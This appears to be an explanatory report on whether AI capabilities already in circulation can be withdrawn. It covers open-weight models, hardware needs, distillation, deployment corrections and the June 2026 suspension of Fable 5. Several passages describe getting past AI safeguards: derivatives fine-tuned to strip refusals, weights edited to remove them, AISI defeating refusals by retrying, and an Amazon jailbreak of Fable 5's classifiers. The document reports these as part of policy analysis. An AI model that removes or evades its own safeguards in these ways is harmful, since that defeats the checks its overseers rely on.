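# Rolling back AI capabilities that are already in circulation

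## What it means to roll back a technology

Rolling back a technology means deliberately reducing the availability or use of something that people already have. Societies have done this with everyday products such as leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants. Whether anyone can do it with an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a newer and harder question, because many models circulate as files, which cost almost nothing to copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, states that once anyone can download a model, a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies" is impossible.

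Someone who calls for a rollback may want to eliminate copies of a technology, end a service, or reduce the number of people using a tool. One of these can happen without the others.

### Models, weights and copies

The core of an AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer produces them through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model gives useful outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, which is called inference, costs far less per use. Anyone who has the weights, suitable hardware and some widely available software can run the model without the developer's help.

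Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights, data and code that anyone may download and use without restriction. The distinction that matters for rollback is between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's machines, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though a licence may restrict their use. People often call these models open source, but most of their developers withhold the training code and data.

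*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what a model's host can still do after release, such as watching for unusual or abusive use, capping the number of requests, improving the safeguards, cutting off particular users and withdrawing the model altogether. The host loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two releases. The developer of one hosted model, which outside evaluators found to be excessively sycophantic and to encourage self-harm, could reverse its release. OpenAI could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

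Copies also change as they spread. Users can create derivatives of a model by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning), merging it with other models, or compressing it to run on cheaper machines. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, thousands of open-weight text models are derivatives fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Some techniques can identify which base model a derivative came from, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a determined user can defeat them.

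Capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This passes on part of the stronger model's ability without anyone copying its weights, so some of a hosted model's ability can remain in circulation even if its weights never left the developer's servers. A model is therefore distinct from a capability, which is something a model enables a person to do and which several models may offer at once. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Withdrawing one model may do little to remove a capability from circulation if people can download another model that is nearly as good.

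A takedown removes a file from a site that offers it, while a recall tries to get back or disable copies that users already hold. Bengio and colleagues judge that takedowns put a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone rehosted or kept. The residual stock is whatever remains in private hands after supply has stopped.

### Five outcomes

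"Rollback" can name at least five results, and each needs its own measure.

| Outcome | What to measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| The provider switches off a service | Whether the model still answers requests, on the provider's site and through every cloud company that resells it | Leaked weights; other models distilled from it |
| New supply stops | Sites that still offer the file, new downloads, new uploads of copies and derivatives; for physical goods, production and sales | Renamed files, private links, copies that pass from hand to hand |
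| Use falls | The provider's logs for a hosted model; surveys and traces in outputs for a downloaded one | Inference on private machines; users who moved to an equivalent product |
| Holders destroy existing copies | Copies destroyed as a share of the copies thought to exist | Errors in the estimate of how many exist |
| The know-how disappears | The time and staff a competent team would need to make the thing again | Anything that only a real attempt would reveal |

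A rollback can end access to a model without removing its weights or the knowledge of how to build it. When a provider switches off a hosted model, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the developer keeps the weights and the know-how and can start the service again. Taking down a downloadable model slows the spread of new copies but leaves existing copies in place.

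Destruction of copies is the hardest outcome to check. Download counts don't reliably show how many copies exist, because one person can download the same file many times and each downloaded file can be copied any number of times. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that even if only a limited group had received a model's weights, authorities might be able to stop further spread but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

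Halting supply works faster when the existing stock is soon used up or wears out. Drivers burn a tank of petrol in days, so ending the supply of a fuel soon ends its use. A well-kept firearm lasts for generations. A weights file does not wear out, although people may stop running it when a better model appears. Bengio and colleagues' sentence rules out only the destruction of all published copies.

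### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave the standard account of why late intervention is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) lays out the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but know too little, and by the time they know enough, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". In 1908, for example, the car's design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time these harms were plain, the car had become what Collingridge calls entrenched, meaning that so many other technologies depended on it that changing it meant changing them too.

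Costly and slow is a weaker claim than impossible. Lead in petrol did eventually go.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, which readers tend to skip. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the arguments around it. The main remedy is to prefer corrigible decisions, in which people can discover mistakes quickly and undo them easily. Others include keeping several technical options open to avoid relying on any one, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. By this standard, hosting a model is a corrigible decision, but publishing its weights is not. Staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually and watches uptake at each step, preserves some corrigibility for a while, but if the last step is publishing the weights, that step still can't be undone.

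Croy objects that corrigibility requires sacrifices, and that early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much of it is worth having. This objection applies to open weights, which let people adapt a model to a minority language, keep sensitive data on their own machines and study the model independently. A developer who keeps the weights private gives up all of these benefits to guard against a harm of unknown size. Croy's own answer is that ignorance is rarely total. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. Similarly, the effects of a model that closely resembles its predecessor should be easier to forecast than those of a model that can do something no earlier one could. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting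 for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### Can anyone un-invent a technology?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom makes a stronger claim than Collingridge. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent."

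In the supporting thought experiment, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a metal object, a battery and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would have the same idea and because explaining the danger would spread it. The authorities could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would remain in the landscape for a long time, and some people would have hidden batteries before the police came. Even if everyone forgot the method, people who revived nuclear physics would rediscover it.

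Bostrom designed this case to have no scarce ingredient. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had the weapons. The basic idea was public in both worlds, but only in the real one could anyone control a material that the weapon required. Bostrom grants that restricting materials works well against some threats. The claim that a technology cannot be un-invented is therefore about know-how, and little follows from it about services, supply or use.

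Some scholars dispute even the claim that know-how cannot be uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if weapons design ceased and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) presents the argument and its evidence. The argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into words and perhaps cannot, like how to ride a bicycle. They learn it from each other through practice. If nobody practiced weapons design for, say, two generations, later engineers would have to reinvent much of the bomb, even with all the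 diagrams.

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, partly because it had taken on plutonium purification but largely because practical matters that had looked simple proved difficult. In interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, the designers insisted that computer models could not replace judgement formed through testing. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) recounts that Soviet designers had a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American device from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original.

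Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought vacuum furnaces, precision presses and relevant computer programs from Western companies, but after about fifteen years it still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended. A main reason was a shortage of skilled people, which these purchases did not make up for. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also cut off the programme's likely source of plutonium.

MacKenzie acknowledges limits to this argument. Just knowing that a bomb is possible would speed up any later attempt. Civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work teach some of the same skills, and nobody can rule out a crude design that needs less of them. The historical record also mixes the time spent designing weapons with the time spent producing fissile material, so we can't tell from it how hard the design alone was. Still, the evidence gives good reason to doubt that know-how, once public,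 stays available forever without any effort to preserve it.

### A file that runs without its makers

Most of that friction disappears for a model's weights. They are a computer file, which MacKenzie gives as an example of a medium that carries explicit knowledge. MacKenzie accepts that explicit knowledge, once widely spread and stored, will survive anything short of social catastrophe.

Model weights also fit the definitions poorly. Like the cyclist's skill, a model's abilities have not been written out as a set of instructions. In 1996 MacKenzie could still call tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into machines. But the argument for uninvention depends on knowledge existing only in people, who retire and die, and not just on its being unarticulated. Anyone can now copy a model's skills perfectly by copying its weights.

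The Iraqi purchases are a closer comparison, since weights are also a finished product that someone else knew how to make. Running a small model on an ordinary computer takes very little skill. The largest open-weight models need costly servers and people who can run them, and good fine-tuning takes practice, but a whole industry has these skills, and it is hard to imagine them lapsing for two generations. Control over hardware may not help much either. *The Closing Window* judges it very likely that even a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of computers that no authority monitors.

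MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument does apply to making new models. Training a frontier model plausibly depends on judgement that teams build up by trial and error, and a long halt would erode that judgement. But the old weights would still work, and anyone who resumed training could study and distil them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) has since broadened uninvention into the "unmaking" of a whole nuclear weapons complex, including its materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, a downloaded model doesn't need such a complex to maintain it.

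### Restraint before use and withdrawal after it

Researchers have also studied whether societies can decline a tempting technology in the first place, and their findings are more encouraging than many people expect. In *Paths Untaken*, Maas (2022) defines restraint as a decision to indefinitely forgo developing a technology, or at least deploying it. The cases include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas suspects that there are more cases of restraint than are known, because unbuilt machines receive little attention and later observers assume that they would never have worked.

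*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three case studies from the research group AI Impacts: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has held back even research into it. Korzekwa attributes such restraint to social norms, especially when combined with enforceable regulation.

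None of this establishes that withdrawal works. A government that declines to build a weapon takes nothing away from anyone, but withdrawal has to deal with users who depend on the product, firms that earn money from it and copies in private hands. Restraint also reinforces itself, which withdrawal cannot do. Korzekwa notes that limits on deployment keep a technology immature, which makes it less useful and harder to trust, so fewer people want it. A published model is already past that stage. Maas and Korzekwa both doubt that even the lessons about restraint apply to AI. Maas observes that past restraint was easier where development took a long time and had no profitable use along the way, or where a single institution owned the work, and that these conditions are weak or absent for AI. Korzekwa is unsure that a taboo could take hold in a field to which many people have already committed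 their careers.

A few of the cases concern things already in use, so they are more relevant here. Maas's list includes the Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms in Japan and the end of American weather-control operations after the Vietnam War. Nuclear power is a partial example. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition made new plants more expensive and reduced their supply in countries that already had nuclear power.

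### Four factors

MacKenzie concludes that uninventing the bomb would take a combination of the decay of tacit knowledge, control over materials, and a change in what states want. The decay of knowledge would help little with files. The other two, along with the means to enforce a rule, suggest four factors for comparing rollbacks.

Substitutes are other products that give users what they wanted from the restricted one. A good substitute makes compliance easier, as it did for CFCs. An AI substitute can also defeat the purpose of the restriction if it has the same dangerous capability.

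A chokepoint is a stage of supply that few actors control and that users cannot easily bypass. Fissile material is a chokepoint for nuclear weapons. There would be none if, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, people could make these weapons from common materials such as glass and batteries. For open-weight models, the possible chokepoints are the sites that host the files and the makers of the chips that run them.

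Enforcement involves detecting and penalising violations, and it depends heavily on what inspectors can see. Korzekwa points out that a nuclear power plant under construction soon becomes obvious, whereas a data centre training an AI model may be difficult to distinguish from one updating a search engine. A model running on a private computer is even harder to notice.

Producer support is the willingness of the firms that make a product to stop making it, or at least not to resist its withdrawal. It depends largely on who profits. The benefits of geoengineering and nuclear power are spread so widely that no single company could have captured most of them, which Korzekwa considers the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show real resistance to temptation. AI developers can charge for what they make, so they have more to lose from a withdrawal. Their support also helps less once the weights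 are public, because a developer who regrets a release has no more access to the downloaded copies than anyone else.

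## Finding out what is in circulation

Anyone who wants to withdraw an AI capability first has to find out where it is. With a hosted model this is simple, because the provider knows which machines run it. With open-weight models this requires an inventory of the files that provide the capability, the sites and companies that host them, the number of downloads and derivatives, the hardware that can run them, and the other models that can do the same thing.

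### Testing for the capability

The inventory has to start by testing what models can do, since someone who wants a capability rarely cares which model supplies it. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. An official who wanted to remove this capability from circulation would have to set the same task for every strong open-weight model.

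Several models often pass the same test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well, so withdrawing any one of these three open-weight models would have left two with similar scores in circulation.

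Testers also have to treat a model as a malicious user would. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often an earlier Z.ai model refused dangerous requests, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the results a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who holds the weights can edit them to remove the refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that researchers got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts, without editing the weights.

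### Names and hashes

Once testers know which models have the capability, they need a way to recognise copies. A model's name isn't enough, because different models can share it. Epoch AI's data on small models include three called "DeepSeek R1", with 8 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). DeepSeek made all three by further training Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the original R1's outputs. The original has 671 billion parameters and needs a server. It would be unclear whether a ban on "DeepSeek R1" covered a smaller version on someone's laptop.

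A search by name can also miss versions of a model, because anyone can rename a file and a hosted version may have a different name. For example, Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3.5 Plus, which Epoch AI lists as the hosted form of a differently named model with 397 billion parameters.

A hash has the opposite problem. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, so a hosting site can find exact copies by automatically checking each upload against a list. But changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, so compressing a model, converting it to another format or fine-tuning it for a few minutes will hide it from such a check, even though the change may matter little to a user. For example, the version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits has the same name as the 16-bit version but different hashes. CAISI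 ran the 8-bit version and confirmed on two benchmarks that the compression had not significantly reduced performance.

A practical inventory would have one entry for each original model, with the hashes of its known versions listed underneath. Investigators could check suspected derivatives with techniques that trace a model to its base model, although a determined user can defeat these techniques.

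### What a copy needs to run

Hardware determines who can use a copy. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in fast memory, and the space they need is easy to calculate:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 8 or 16 bits per parameter, and users often compress them to 4 bits, which reduces quality somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB, which fits on a good laptop. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 500 GB. Data centres run such models on accelerators, specialised chips that often have 80 GB of memory each. Since 500 ÷ 80 = 6.25, the weights alone require at least seven chips.

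| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest plausible machine at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Good laptop or gaming computer |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 117.5 GB | Workstation with more than 128 GB, or two 80 GB accelerators |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Server with at least seven 80 GB accelerators |
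| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Several servers, with at least eighteen 80 GB accelerators |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it has processed so far. This grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, such as 22 billion out of 235 billion in one Qwen model. This makes them faster, but all the parameters still have to be in memory.

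Someone with a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop is almost impossible to reach. No company sees what the model is doing, and the only intermediary was the site that offered the download. A trillion-parameter model has to run on a server that the user owns or rents, and cloud companies know who their customers are. Many people don't rent a server, because other companies run open-weight models and charge by the amount of text, and any of these companies could stop offering a model. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Kimi K2.5 appears under both its developer, Moonshot, and an American host, Fireworks.

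Using an open-weight model through a hosting company is cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Few people therefore have a reason to buy a server, so much of the use of the largest open-weight models probably goes through companies that could refuse it. People with the most to hide are the most likely to buy their own hardware, and limits on chip sales could affect only this group.

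The distinction between laptops and servers is also unclear. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter about running models at home, describes hobbyists who connect several machines to get past the 128 GB memory limit of one. Four machines would have 512 GB, which would fit the weights of a trillion-parameter model but leave very little working memory.

### Counting downloads and use

Download counts, such as gpt-oss-120b's 3 million a month, are easy to find but don't reliably show how many copies exist. They are even less reliable for estimating the number of users, since a company that downloads a model once may serve it to a million customers. A site's count also leaves out copies on other sites, and may count compressed versions by other uploaders separately. Counts of derivatives depend largely on uploaders declaring which model they started from, and someone who has removed a model's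 safeguards and wants to avoid attention has good reason not to declare it.

Publicity is also a poor guide to how much a model is used. DeepSeek's original R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) assert that nobody used it for economically valuable work. But they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. If they are right, withdrawing an open-weight model would now disrupt far more businesses than it would have in early 2025.

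Usage data are a more relevant measure. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, counts the tokens (fragments of words) that each processes. In *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over the year to late 2025. Their share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

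These figures are a year old and describe an unusual group of users. OpenRouter mostly serves developers who like to switch between models. Its counts leave out people who use an AI developer's own app, companies that buy directly from a cloud provider, and anyone running a model on their own machine. The counts could show whether a withdrawal had changed behaviour in one visible part of the market, but not whether users had stopped using the model or moved it to private hardware. A fall might also only mean that a newer model had come out.

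### How far open models trail closed ones

The inventory also has to cover what will soon be available. Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400), so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks.

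| Date | Evaluator | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, models since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
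| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has no clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general lag as slightly longer than in October 2025, but AISI's estimate for hacking fell from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

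Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI has never published, they scored 42% and 78%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to what a model lets people do.

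A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a popular index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap obscures which capabilities the open models have.

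An inventory that recorded Kimi K3 only as "some months behind" would miss which attacks it can and can't carry out. AISI and CAISI tested the model together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which would be roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. The network was weakly defended, and the testers gave the model initial access. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

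The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long withdrawing a closed model would delay public access to its capabilities. If a developer permanently switched off its best hosted model, people could probably download something comparable within four to eight months, unless open-weight developers slowed down too. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

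### From servers to personal computers

The strongest open-weight models need servers, so there is a further delay before people can run the same capability at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months on four measures of performance. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, came out in July 2025 and scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model when it came out seven months earlier, had scored 75%.

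Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be longer. The estimate also predates the jumps of April 2026, which small models may not have matched.

If both estimates still roughly hold, then for perhaps several months anyone can download a model with a given capability, but most people can run it only on rented machines. Hosting companies could still restrict most use during this period, but not once a model that fits on a gaming computer can do the same thing.

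### Distillation

A capability can also return through distillation, even if nobody has kept the original file. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains another model on the rest. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, while Alibaba's own version of that Qwen model scored 47%.

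On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models without permission. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that since at least late 2024, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions. In the advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies claim that such campaigns form "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

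The Chinese government rejected this. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, and said that American companies use it too and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures. It mostly disputed that distillation is wrong, and did much less to dispute that Chinese companies do it.

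The advisory's claim about the "core" of their strategy is harder to judge, because the number of tokens shows heavy use of the American models but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, making the more cautious claim that theft by distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

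Distillation also has limits, because a distilled model learns mainly from the answers its developer collected. If a hosted model refuses to write attacks on browsers, a distiller gets few examples of them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on such attacks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

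Switching off a hosted model stops other developers from collecting more of its answers for distillation, but they keep the answers they have already saved. With an open-weight model, the developer can't stop the collection either, because anyone with a copy can generate as many answers as their hardware allows. The developer also has no logs that would show this happening.

### Cheaper retraining

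Even without a stronger model to learn from, a developer can train a new model to the same level, and this gets cheaper every year as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years, even if the price of computing stayed the same.

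More recent models suggest that developers can catch up with the leaders using even less of the computing power the leaders needed. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 three months later. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth as much computing power. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with roughly an eighty-sixth of the computing power, although Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

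These comparisons probably overstate how much training methods improved. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computing power for its level of capability, and if the Chinese companies did distil American models, the American developers paid part of the cost of their training. But the reason the second model was cheaper hardly matters for a rollback. A developer who trains an equivalent model from scratch needs no copy of the withdrawn one, so even a perfect search for the old files would miss the new model.

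## Switching off a model that its developer still hosts

A developer that hosts a model can restrict it or switch it off within hours, and can usually undo the decision. Deciding how much to restrict the model is harder, and so is dealing with the people and products that rely on it.

### From rate limits to full shutdown

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced an early framework for these decisions. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted it from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They limited it to hosted models because they considered the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" on models that anyone can download. Their options, roughly from mildest to most severe, are:

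| Option | What the provider does | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Caps the number of requests, users or applications | Speed and scale, especially for large automated jobs |
| Narrower features | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in, or removes tools, fine-tuning or autonomy | Certain tasks, including some harmless ones |
| Approved users only | Blocks everyone who is not on a list | All access, for people who are not on the list |
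| Return to an earlier version | Runs an older model in place of the current one | Whatever has improved since |
| Full shutdown | Stops running the model, and may also destroy the weights | Everything the model did |

O'Brien and colleagues mention returning to an earlier version only briefly, in their discussion of shutdown, because the older model may have the same fault. The provider can reverse all of these steps except destroying the weights.

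A provider can combine the options to suit the danger. Filtering outputs works for a narrow threat such as designs for biological weapons, while rate limits work for harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly cap on requests, which lets users' automated agents run without interruption. When the company learns that some of the agents are part of a campaign to destabilise a small country, it restores the old cap for everyone except customers on a list it drew up beforehand, such as emergency services. In another scenario, attackers are using a model to get instructions for airborne rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

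Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service for twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a running model, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in production. Anthropic, for example, limits customers on its first tier to 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier to 4,000. All four providers can filter outputs and control which customers have access. Two of the three companies that Ansari studied most closely offer a way to suspend or revoke a running deployment.

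These findings assume that the provider cooperates and that the user is not especially skilled. Providers also know which account sent a request and can often control which region's data centres process it, but they cannot determine the user's citizenship from either. This gap mattered a great deal in June 2026. Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

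On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. When a classifier blocks an exchange, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

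Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials on another subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the government already suspected a South Korean company with access to Mythos of having ties to China, and that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

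*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing an Anthropic source, that officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Hours of talks failed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

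Journalists who saw the letter described the government's reasons differently. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it, which would fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specific details.

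In public, officials mostly criticised Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the export controls "a last resort".

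Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argued that probably no company can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based in statute. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

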